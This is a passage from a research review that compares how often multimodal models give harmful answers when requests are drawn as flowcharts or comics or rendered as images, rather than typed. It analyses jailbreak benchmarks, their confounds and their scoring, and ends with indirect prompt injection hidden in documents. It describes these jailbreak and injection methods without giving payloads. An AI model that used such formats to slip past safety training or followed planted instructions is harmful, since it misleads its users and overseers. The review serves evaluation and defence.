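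People and models also differ in which tasks they do well. In an earlier, larger pool of tasks, people were most accurate on the visual ones (84 per cent) and least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic ones (76 per cent). The models scored 83 per cent on visual tasks and 98 per cent on mathematical ones. Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because the two sets of tasks differ and they picked tasks that some model had failed. The reversed order is still informative, because a diagram can replace mathematical work with visual work, which people do better and most of these models do worse.

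Other tests show a similar weakness. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine small visual cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, three models scored between 18 and 30 per cent, while two people averaged 67 per cent. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, and the best model beat the human average in one of the benchmark's 12 task types. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions, which people find easy.

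### Newer models, and cases where a picture helps

Newer models are narrowing the gap between reading diagrams and reading text, so the evidence against diagrams may soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o at recovering links. On the visual tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on tasks with and without images differed by only 8 points.

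However, parity would not be enough for the reconstruction claim, which requires the diagram to be easier for the model than the prose. Sun and colleagues report the largest gains from images on questions about scientific articles, where all five models they tested did better with images of the PDF pages than with typed text. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9 to 77.3 per cent. They think this is because the models' training data contains many PDFs. They also made the images from the relevant pages of each article, so the models may have had less to search through if the typed versions were longer. These were pages of prose, so the result has more to do with familiarity with documents than with the benefits of drawing relations.

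The TextFlow experiments include an exception that is closer to the question, in which GPT-4o did better with images than with one kind of code. Ye and colleagues used three kinds. Mermaid and Graphviz list each link. PlantUML describes the flowchart as nested instructions, much like a computer program, and leaves the reader to work out many of the links. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o scored 72.0 per cent from the images and 70.4 per cent from error-free PlantUML. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the larger sample shows a clearer one. On questions about the shape of the chart, GPT-4o scored 58.9 per cent from the images, 53.6 per cent from its own PlantUML transcriptions and 78.8 per cent from Graphviz.

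A drawing can therefore help a model more than text that leaves the links implicit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.6 per cent from error-free Graphviz and 74.6 per cent from error-free PlantUML, which also supports the idea that explicit structure makes reasoning easier. Part of Graphviz's advantage may come from the questions about shape, which Singh and colleagues generated from a list of links. But the benefit was largest when the structure was typed, as expected from the argument about transformers.

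### What this means for the reconstruction claim

In these results, models generally identify relations more accurately from a typed list of links than from a drawing. Easier reconstruction of those relations is therefore a weak explanation for any drop in refusals that is specific to drawings.

Models read simple diagrams well, but Larkin and Simon's theory predicts little benefit from those. It predicts the most benefit for procedures with many branches and dependencies, whose diagrams are densely connected, and models miss the most links in such diagrams.

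The evidence does not rule out the explanation. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues gave models the original articles to answer from, which would have compared prose with a flowchart directly, though Singh and colleagues mention this as a possible future task. PlantUML's poor results suggest that models, particularly the newest ones, might do better with a drawing than with prose that leaves many links unstated.

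## Harmful requests drawn as flowcharts compared with the same requests in prose

The reading benchmarks use harmless questions, which a model has no reason to refuse. A few studies have instead given models harmful requests as drawings. One also gave the models the content of its flowcharts as typed text. That study is the closest thing to a direct test, but its conditions differed in more than format.

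### An early test with no prose

Zou, Li and Chen (2024) introduced Flow-JD in *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* and describe it as the first dataset for testing model safety with flowcharts. They chose 70 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and made two flowcharts for each, one by hand and one with an image generator. A classifier trained on human judgements scored the answers of seven models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

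| Model | Hand-made | Machine-generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 17.1 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 84.3 | 10.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 80.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4V | 70.0 | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 70.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen-Chat-VL | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.1 | 12.9 |

Zou and his co-authors think that models that understand images well are easier to attack this way. GPT-4V rated the hand-made charts as closer matches to the requests. But the success rates don't separate refusals from misreadings, so the gap between the columns may have little to do with safety training.

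The comparison shows that attaching a picture is not enough to produce a rate like GPT-4o's 92.8 per cent. Both columns come from images sent with the same typed text, so the content of the picture must matter. The study did not test the 70 requests in prose, so it cannot show whether the flowcharts weakened refusal. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that 70 flowcharts are too few for a full evaluation, and that someone needs to measure how a model's skill at reading flowcharts affects the results.

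### The same steps, typed and drawn

*FC-Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct comparison. It tested seven models on 50 AdvBench requests, each presented in three ways: as typed text, as typed text followed by a list of steps for carrying it out, and as a flowchart showing the request and steps. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with two figures for the flowcharts because each request had three different drawings.

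| Model | Request typed | Request and steps typed | Flowchart, one drawing | Flowchart, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 36 | 76 | 94 |
| Llava-Next | 6 | 16 | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0 | 0 | 84 | 90 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0 | 6 | 68 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Newer models have long since replaced all seven, so the rates say little about current products. The pattern across the columns is still informative.

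Some of the increase occurs without an image. Adding typed steps to the bare request raised Gemini 1.5's rate from 2 to 36 per cent, almost half of the rise seen with a single flowchart. Comparing only the bare request with the flowchart would therefore overstate the effect of the drawing, because the flowchart also adds content. For Qwen2-VL, the typed steps made no difference, and the whole increase came with the flowchart.

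The difference between the second and third conditions also matters for the reconstruction claim. In the example in the published version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the typed steps are a numbered list, which already makes the order explicit and is closer to structured text than to prose. If explicit order were the reason flowcharts lower refusals, the list should have had much of the same effect. It had some of that effect in Gemini 1.5, less in Llava-Next and InternVL-2.5, and none in the other four models.

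GPT-4o's results also differ sharply between the two flowchart studies, with an attack success rate of 92.8 per cent in one and between 8 and 30 per cent in the other. Both studies took their requests from AdvBench, but they used different requests, drawings, typed text and judges, and probably different versions of GPT-4o. There is no way to tell which of these differences was responsible, and a single success rate for flowcharts would be meaningless even for one model.

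### Three chances and fifty requests

The highest figures in the table count a request as a success if any of its three drawings got a harmful answer. The typed requests had only one version each. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

1 − (1 − p)³

With p = 0.36, the rate for Gemini 1.5 with typed steps, this comes to 74 per cent. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so three typed versions would probably have reached a lower rate. Still, comparing 36 with 94 per cent clearly overstates the effect of the drawing, and comparing 36 with 76 per cent is fairer.

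The figures for a single drawing are uncertain. Another table in *FC-Attack* gives 80 per cent instead of 76 for what appears to be the same drawing and model. For GPT-4o, the main table gives 8 per cent, which is the lowest rate among the three drawings. The highest was 24 per cent and the average was about 15.

Fifty requests also leave a good deal of room for chance. For x successes in n requests, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval is

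[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Applied to the results for Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, the formula gives these ranges:

| Result | Successes | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, any of three drawings | 47 of 50 | 94% | 84 to 98% |
| Gemini 1.5, one drawing | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63 to 86% |
| Gemini 1.5, steps typed | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24 to 50% |
| Claude 3.5, any of three drawings | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1 to 13% |
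| Claude 3.5, steps typed | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 to 7% |

Chance does not plausibly explain the results for Gemini 1.5, Llava-Next, Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2.5, even with one drawing. It could explain Claude 3.5's two successes in 50, which are compatible with no effect. GPT-4o had four successes with one drawing and none with typed steps. If the format made no difference, each of those four requests would have been equally likely to succeed in either condition, and the probability of all four succeeding in the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so this result is weak evidence of an effect. GPT-4o's 15 successes with any of three drawings are too many to attribute to chance, but they came from three attempts per request.

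These intervals cover only the chance variation from testing few requests. They do not account for errors by the judge, a general chat model. Judges of this kind missed many harmful answers in the comparison with human votes.

### The accompanying text

The three conditions did not use the same accompanying text. An illustration in the published version shows an added instruction with the flowchart but none with the typed request or the typed steps. The appendix of *FC-Attack* gives further framing text for the flowcharts, and the paper reports nothing similar for the typed conditions.

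This is a serious problem because framing alone can change refusals, as Wei and colleagues found with typed requests. Li and colleagues found that the typed text also matters a great deal when there is a picture. They showed ten models images of harmful text. The models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time when the image came with a harmless typed question, and between 61 and 100 per cent when it came with a neutral typed template. Similarly, *FC-Attack* reports that adding a typed safety instruction to the flowcharts cut the average success rate from 58.6 per cent to as little as 1.7 per cent.

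Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' defences are weaker for images than for text. That may be true, but their comparison cannot establish it, because only the flowchart had added framing. It got more harmful answers than the typed steps, but they did not test typed steps with the same framing. If those had also reached 76 per cent on Gemini 1.5, the drawing would have contributed nothing. If they had stayed at 36 per cent, the evidence that the drawing itself made a difference would be much stronger.

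Qwen2-VL had the largest rise in the study, from 0 to 84 per cent, but the framing was introduced at the same time as the drawing. Either one, or the two in combination, could account for the whole rise.

### A flowchart with one step

The strongest evidence against the easier-reconstruction explanation comes from a different test in *FC-Attack*, which used flowcharts containing only the first part of the procedure. Flowcharts with a single step succeeded against Gemini 1.5 in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for full flowcharts. Both figures count a case as a success if any of three drawings of the flowchart worked.

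| Model | One step | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 88 | 90 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86 | 94 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 82 | 90 |
| Llava-Next | 70 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2 | 4 |

In Larkin and Simon's theory, a diagram helps mainly by reducing search, but a one-step chart has almost nothing to search because it has no branches, distant conditions or order to recover. Averaged over the seven models, one-step charts still scored 50 per cent, against 59 per cent for the full charts. Most of the effect therefore occurred with almost no structure in the drawing.

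This comparison is also cleaner than the main one because both versions were images and nothing in the paper suggests that the accompanying text changed. It leaves the image channel, the added framing and the unfamiliar format as possible causes.

Adding steps to the flowchart made a difference in Llava-Next and perhaps in GPT-4o. The chart's structure might explain this, but a longer chart also contains more content, and typed steps had already raised the rates of some models. To show that structure is responsible, researchers would also have to add steps to a typed list and find that the rate rises less there.

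It is also hard to treat any of these successes as reconstruction, because the input already contained steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the flowcharts as partly harmful information that leads the models to provide additional harmful detail, which is elaboration. When the chart contained only one step, the model must have supplied nearly everything else from what it already knew, and the drawing can't have helped it find the order of steps that weren't there.

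With a full chart, by contrast, a model could restate the steps in longer sentences, and a judge might score the answer as harmful although it added little to the request. *FC-Attack* does not report how much of each answer was new. The typed steps carry the same risk, which may partly explain why they did better than the bare request on Gemini 1.5.

### Comic strips and their typed versions

A later study, *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026), included more of the missing controls but used comic strips instead of flowcharts. Like a flowchart, a comic uses position to show order, but it tells a story and has no connecting lines. Tan, Hu and Lee built a benchmark called ComicJailbreak from 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on sensitive topics, placed each request in one or more short comics, and tested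 20 models.

The comics produced harmful answers far more often than the plain typed requests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave harmful answers to 29 per cent of the typed requests and 90.5 per cent of those drawn as comics. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 6.5 and 39 per cent. As in *FC-Attack*, the comic figures count a request as a success if any of its drawings worked, while each typed request had one attempt.

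Tan and colleagues also wrote the requests across three unrelated pictures. On 16 of the 20 models, all three versions succeeded less often than the typed request. If putting a request in an image were enough to make it succeed more often, the reverse would have happened.

The more useful experiment tested the story without the drawing. It compared the short request alone, the comic's story in typed text, and the comic itself on three open models. The figures below count any version of a request, so the number of attempts no longer favours the drawings.

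| Model | Request alone | Story typed | Story drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

Gemma answered more requests when they were typed as a story than when they were drawn as a comic. In Qwen the difference was five requests out of 200, which is well within chance. Only Llama answered many more of the drawn versions, but the typed story still accounted for more than half of its total rise over the short request. Comparing only the short request with the comic would have suggested that drawings had a large effect on all three models.

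The first column also shows that rewording and extra attempts more than doubled Gemma 3 12B's rate of harmful answers, without a story or a picture. The model gave harmful answers to 19.5 per cent of the original typed requests, and to 43 per cent when a harmful answer to any of several rewordings counted.

The structure of the comics seems to have mattered little. When Tan and colleagues removed part of the sequence, the success rates changed by no more than 6 points. The one-step result for flowcharts was similar, although comics and procedures are ordered differently.

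The authors warn that the comics combine a visual story with other kinds of framing, any of which could weaken refusal separately, and that the typed results prevent them from attributing the effect to the visual channel alone. They call for versions that differ in only one factor. They conclude that the story and its framing account for most of the effect and that the drawing adds to it in some models. The study covers three fairly small open models, and the evidence that drawing adds to the effect comes mainly from Llama.

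Gemma refused 28 per cent of the harmless requests when they were typed alone, 8 per cent inside a typed story and none inside a comic. It also refused fewer harmful requests, so the story may have made it less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Llama does not fit that explanation, because its refusals of harmless requests rose from 8 per cent to 29 per cent with the typed story and 13 per cent with the comic, while its harmful answers also increased in both cases. These refusal counts are crude because they rely on matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

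Judging errors could also account for small differences between typed and drawn versions. Tan and colleagues had people label 2,869 answers and compared the labels with a majority vote of three automated judges. On harmful requests, the vote missed 18 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. On harmless requests, it missed 42 per cent and wrongly flagged 23 per cent. Gemma often attached disclaimers to its answers to the typed stories, so the judges may not have made the same mistakes on both formats. That alone could matter for a gap of 7 points, but it could hardly explain the rise from 14.5 to 87.5 per cent in Qwen.

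### Newer models

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flowchart part of *FC-Attack* on more recent models, giving each model the same 1,100 flowcharts covering 55 kinds of harm. GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 71 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37 per cent and Gemma 4 26B to 19 per cent. The sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way.

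Claude Opus 4.8's 67 per cent and Claude 3.5's 4 per cent are not comparable, so they don't show that safety training has got worse. The newer set includes requests for medical, legal and financial advice, where it is less obvious that a model should refuse. The judge was different too. Gallivanone and colleagues note that harmful content in their results often appeared in longer answers alongside harmless context, and they describe their rates as relative to the chosen judge, not as ground truth. They also counted empty replies, which probably came from content filters, as failed attacks, so their figures describe the whole service, including its filters. The Claude models returned more empty replies than the others.

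The choice of scoring method can produce differences this large even when the models stay the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same eight text attacks on three models in three ways. The average success rate was 68, 20 or 27 per cent depending on the method, and the ranking of the attacks also changed. Each of the four studies of drawings described here used a different judge or panel of judges, so comparisons across studies are much less reliable than comparisons within one.

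*PHANTOM* shows that flowcharts with accompanying text still get many harmful answers from models released in 2026. It doesn't compare the drawings with prose, typed steps or typed framing, so it adds nothing to the 2025 results on whether the diagrams cause these answers.

Recent comparisons that include typed requests use pictures of words, not flowcharts, and their results conflict. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models on 100 harmful requests, each time with a typed reminder about safety. The requests succeeded more often in images than as text: 51.5 per cent against 0 for LLaVA-CoT, 39.2 against 25.3 for R1-OneVision, and 21 against 2 for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. *MMJailBench*, which varies one factor at a time, found that instructions in images succeeded less often than typed ones.

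## Separating the effect of structure from the effect of pixels

*FC-Attack* restructured the request, put it in an image and changed the accompanying text all at once, so its results do not show which change mattered. Other studies come closer to changing one thing at a time. Some put a harmful request into a structured format but keep it as text, and others show the model ordinary wording as an image.

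### Structure without an image

In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests in text-based data formats and query languages. Models from 2024 generally refused these versions less often than the same requests in plain English. In *GraphAttack*, He and Wang (2025) used text-based graph notations to get harmful answers from commercial models. They argue that safety training catches harm in ordinary language better than in formal notation.

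A change of format can therefore weaken refusal without any image. Both easier reconstruction and mismatched generalisation predict this, but the first predicts that the clearest formats will lower refusals most, while the second predicts that the rarest, least familiar formats will.

The limited evidence favours unfamiliarity as the explanation. Yoosuf and colleagues found that the stronger models refused one common format more reliably than another, probably because the first already appeared in known collections of adversarial requests. He and Wang suggest that a graph notation people can read easily may also be easier for safety training to catch, though they did not measure this. The typed steps in *FC-Attack* fit the same pattern, since a numbered list is explicit but very familiar, and it made no difference in most of the models.

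Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Yoosuf and colleagues also tried formats invented for the study, which no safety training can have covered. One of the two models they tested still refused most of these requests, presumably because it recognised the harm from the content. An unfamiliar format alone may weaken refusal in some models but not in others.

Both studies also confound format with framing, because the new formats changed the kind of answer the request called for. A cleaner test would ask for the same kind of answer in every format, and would compare these formats with one that is just as rare but no more explicit than prose.

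### The same instruction, typed and rendered

The largest test of pixels without added structure is *MMJailBench*. Each of its cases combines four things: one of 272 harmful requests, one of six ways of framing it, one of five kinds of related picture, and one of two ways of delivering the instruction, typed or rendered. Every combination appears once, which gives

272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320

cases per model, and 261,120 answers from 16 models. GPT-5 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success. On a sample that human experts also scored, the success rate from GPT-5's labels was within 0.3 percentage points of theirs.

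The typed and rendered cases therefore contain the same requests, framings and pictures. Because both include a picture, the comparison separates the effect of rendering the words from the effect of attaching an image, a control that *FC-Attack* lacked.

A model that misreads a rendered instruction will rarely give a harmful answer, which could make it look safer than it is. *MMJailBench* therefore also reports a rate that leaves out the inputs a model misunderstood:

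conditional success rate = successes / (all cases − misunderstood cases)

| Instruction | Misunderstood | Success, all cases | Success, misunderstood cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
| Rendered | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |

The success rate of rendered instructions was 10.1 points lower than that of typed ones, and misreading accounts for only about 1.6 of those points. Typed instructions also succeeded more often in all 18 of the benchmark's narrower categories of harm, by 5.8 to 12.5 points.

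The models differ widely, which the pooled figures don't show. The table gives each model's success rate over all its cases, the gap between typed and rendered instructions, and the gap between the most and least successful framings. *MMJailBench* reports the size of each gap between typed and rendered instructions, but not which of the two had the higher success rate.

| Model | Success, all cases (%) | Typed–rendered gap (points) | Framing gap (points) |
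|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 34.3 | 59.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 52.3 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.8 | 13.6 | 79.0 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 53.5 | 10.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.4 | 9.7 | 42.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 73.3 | 8.3 | 51.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.0 | 4.6 | 88.3 |
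| Grok 4 Fast | 44.0 | 4.1 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1 | 1.5 | 62.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 49.5 | 1.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.9 | 0.8 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 32.1 |

Some of the directions follow from arithmetic. Let P be the sum of the gaps for models that gave more harmful answers to typed instructions, and N the sum for models that gave more to rendered ones. All 16 models answered the same number of cases, so the signed gaps must average out to the pooled difference of 10.11 points:

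P + N = 212.5

P − N = 16 × 10.11 ≈ 161.8

This makes N about 25.4. A model with a larger gap can't have been more vulnerable to rendered instructions, so the models with the three largest gaps must all have been more vulnerable to typed ones. No single gap in the table is close to 25.4, so at least two models must have been more vulnerable to rendered instructions.

The separate success rates can also be calculated for the three models where the direction of the difference is known. Typed instructions succeeded about 67 per cent of the time on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, against 16 per cent for rendered ones, compared with 53 and 19 per cent on Kimi K2.5 and 47 and 13 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. These three models account for almost three quarters of the pooled difference. Across the other 13, typed instructions succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often on average. Rendering an instruction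 therefore made a large difference in a few models and little in most, and it did not consistently raise success.

In every model except LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, framing affected success more than whether the instructions were typed or rendered. Averaged over the models, success ranged from 23 per cent with one framing to 64 per cent with another. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a range across six framings tends to be wider than a difference between two formats, but in most models the contrast is far too large for this to explain it.

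One of the six framings put explicit structure into the typed instruction by asking the model to fill in a fixed set of sections. Its average success rate was 60 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for a fictional story and 57 per cent for an academic analysis, so explicit structure was not unusually effective as a framing. However, this structure organised the answer rather than the steps of the request, so it is only loosely comparable to a flowchart.

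The pictures had a smaller effect, which came mostly from what they showed rather than from their presence. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 34.8 per cent with no picture, 35.5 to 37.0 per cent with a blank or irrelevant one, and 43.2 to 47.7 per cent with one related to the request.

*MMJailBench* presented every instruction with one of the six framings, so its results do not show how rendering affects a plain request. It also measures success rather than refusal. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested wrote shorter answers to images, and a short, vague answer is unlikely to score 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. The conditional rate excludes misunderstood inputs but not weak answers, so rendered instructions may have succeeded less often without the models refusing them more often.

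### Studies in which rendering weakened refusal

Other studies found that models became less safe when harmful words moved into an image. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) tested four older open models, two from the LLaVA-1.6 family and two from VILA-1.5. They took typed requests about cyberattacks, medical harm and hate speech and moved only the key phrases into an image. All four models then refused less often. The drop was clearest for the medical requests. On some of the other sets, the models had already refused few of the typed requests.

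This design changed more than the channel. The models had to combine the typed part of the request with the part in the image, and the typed part on its own no longer looked harmful. The models also understood split requests less well, including harmless ones. Downer and colleagues report that refusals fell even among answers that showed understanding. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, though a human check found this method correct 93 per cent of the time.

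In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) moved the whole instruction into an image. They used an existing benchmark whose requests cover 13 topics and come in four versions: text only, and text with each of three kinds of picture. They compared each version with a copy in which the instruction was rendered as an image. Doing this for each topic on three open models gave 156 comparisons. Rendering the instruction raised the attack success rate in 126 of them, and the average change across all 156 was a rise of 6.99 points. The average rise was 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 7.9 for InternVL3-38B and 9.3 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B.

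The text-only version produced the largest average rise in success, 11.6 points. The rise averaged about 20 points in four topics (legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions) and about 8 in the other nine. For requests about plainly illegal activity, success barely changed on two of the models, rising from 0 to 1 per cent on Qwen and staying at 0 on InternVL. Much of the effect therefore comes from topics where it is less obvious that a model should refuse.

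Misreading is an unlikely cause. In a separate test, smaller models from the same three families copied out rendered passages almost perfectly, scoring between 98 and 100 on a measure of overlap with the original.

A general tendency to trust images doesn't explain the rise either. Lee and colleagues mostly studied harmless questions. They gave a model a passage that contradicted what it already believed and recorded whether it accepted the passage. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B accepted passages rendered as images slightly more often than typed ones. LLaVA-v1.6-34B accepted rendered passages 9 to 10 points less often, yet it had the largest rise in harmful answers to rendered requests.

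*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared matched visual and textual disguises of harmful requests on six models and found a large gap on only one. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual disguise succeeded at least once in five tries for 40.9 per cent of requests, against 10.7 per cent for the textual one. The gaps on the other five models were less than 9 points, and on two of those models the textual disguise succeeded more often.

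### Why the results differ

The comparisons differ in the models they cover, in what the typed version contained and in what they measured.

| Study | Models | Picture with the typed version | Change with the words in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMJailBench* | 16, open and commercial | Yes | Success fell by 10.1 points |
| Lee and colleagues, text-only version | 3 open | No | Success rose by 11.6 points |
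| Lee and colleagues, version with a generated picture | 3 open | Yes | Success rose by 5.0 points |
| Downer and colleagues | 4 older, open | No | Refusals fell |
| Azulay and colleagues | 6, open and commercial | No | Success rose by 30.2 points on one model and changed by −0.6 to 8.2 on the others |

If the typed version has no picture, the comparison adds an image and changes the channel at the same time. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the rise in success rate was less than half as large when the typed version already came with a generated picture. The picture may therefore account for part of the larger rise. But many requests with generated pictures already succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, which left little room for a further rise, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the picture.

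The starting rate could also explain why *MMJailBench* found the opposite effect. Its framings had already raised the success rate of typed instructions to 51 per cent. If a framing persuades a model less when read from an image, rendering will lower that rate. When a model almost always refuses a plain request, the success rate can hardly fall, so any sizeable change must be an increase. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by rendering the same requests with and without framing.

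The results for individual models conflict less than the averages do. *MMJailBench* includes smaller models related to two that Lee and colleagues tested. Their gaps were small, at 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.6 for InternVL3-8B, but the directions are unknown. The pooled drop comes mainly from three models that neither Lee and colleagues nor Downer and colleagues tested.

Differences in scoring add further uncertainty. Downer and colleagues counted refusals, while *MMJailBench* counted answers detailed enough to act on. If an image makes a model less likely to refuse but also less thorough, both counts can fall, and both sets of results would be correct.

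Rendering words as pixels therefore makes some models more likely to give a harmful answer and others less likely, by amounts that depend on the request and its framing. This weakens the case for the image channel as a general explanation of the flowchart results, though it could still explain them for a particular model. None of these studies tested Gemini 1.5 or Qwen2-VL, where *FC-Attack* found some of its largest increases.

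### Which property of an image matters

A picture can also vary in how many parts it has, how detailed it is and how closely it relates to the request. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these properties in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, using images from four published attacks, 313 harmful requests and five models. They kept the harmful instruction the same and measured each image before showing it to a model.

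They attribute a difference in success to one property only if no other measured property changed, a condition most of their comparisons do not meet. If several changed, they attribute the difference to all of them jointly.

A flawed early test shows why the rule is useful. Success on Gemma 3 4B rose by 46 points as the number of panels in the image went from one to twelve. However, the request was not visible in the smallest version and was visible in the largest, so the model may have had nothing harmful to answer at first. The rise is therefore not strong evidence that more complex images weaken refusal.

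Chen and colleagues then ran a corrected test that changed only the number of distinct regions around the request, keeping the request's visibility and the overall layout the same. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | One region | Three regions | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 |

Neither model showed a detectable effect. The 3.5-point rise on Qwen3-VL-8B could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The design could reliably detect only effects of about 6 to 10 points or larger, so a smaller one may exist.

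This is some evidence against the idea that visual complexity distracts a model from the harm in a request. It is weaker evidence about diagrams, because the regions were unrelated pictures with no lines or order connecting them. Chen and colleagues also note that the test varied the number of different regions, not the number of panels, and they leave the role of panel structure open.

Only one effect satisfied their rule. Some images combined the request with generated pictures of a related scene. Chen and colleagues swapped these pictures among the requests, so that each request came with pictures made for another. This kept the set of pictures the same and barely changed the measured amount of detail. On Qwen3-VL-8B, success fell by 11.9 percentage points (p = 0.0001). The other four models showed no significant effect.

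This result may mean that a related picture makes the model more willing to answer, or that a harmful picture on another topic makes it more cautious. Swapping pictures only within the same category of harm still lowered success, by 8.9 points, but Chen and colleagues did not test harmless generated scenes, which would settle the question. The original effect is also only slightly larger than the disagreement of about 10 points between their judges. That disagreement matters less in a comparison within one model, unless the judge errs more often on one of the two sets of answers.

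The result agrees with *MMJailBench*, where related pictures raised the success rate of attacks and irrelevant ones barely raised it. A flowchart of a harmful procedure is always related to the request, so comparing it with a blank or unrelated picture would mix the effect of structure with the effect of relevance. A better control would be a picture on the same topic with no boxes or arrows.

Incidental features of a drawing can also matter. On Gemma 3 4B, results for two versions of the same type of image differed by 19 points (60 against 41 per cent), apparently because of their different padding and borders. Chen and colleagues had not planned to study this and sampled only one answer per request, but the gap is larger than the one effect whose cause they could identify. A study that uses a single drawing style for each request may be measuring the style as much as the content. Style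 could also help explain why the attack success rate against GPT-4o in *FC-Attack* varied so much among three drawings of the same flowcharts.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Another line of research, on indirect prompt injection, finds that putting words into an image makes models much less likely to act on them. In this kind of attack, an outsider plants an instruction in a document that a user later asks a model about. The model should answer the user's question and ignore the planted instruction.

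Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models 191 documents, either as text or as page images. Instructions planted in the documents asked the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a set format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. In a test of the marker and format instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B followed them in 70.96 per cent of cases when the document was text and 1.11 per cent when it was an image.

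This test measures whether a model obeys an instruction from someone who has no authority to give it. The instruction is to add a marker to the answer, which is harmless, so the result is not evidence that images strengthen refusal. In the studies of harmful requests, the instruction comes from the user, and the model should refuse it because it is harmful.

The size of the drop also depended on the instruction and the model. For two of the three instructions, the table gives the percentage of cases in which each model carried out the instruction, across the full set of documents.

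| Model | Add a marker, text | Add a marker, image | Replace the answer, text | Replace the answer, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B almost never added a marker when the document was an image, but it still replaced its answer in 78 per cent of cases. Liu and colleagues also ran a variant of the test that allowed up to eight attempts per document, each with a different instruction. Qwen's gap between text and images for adding a marker shrank from 37 points to 3, but GPT-5-nano's gap remained significant throughout.

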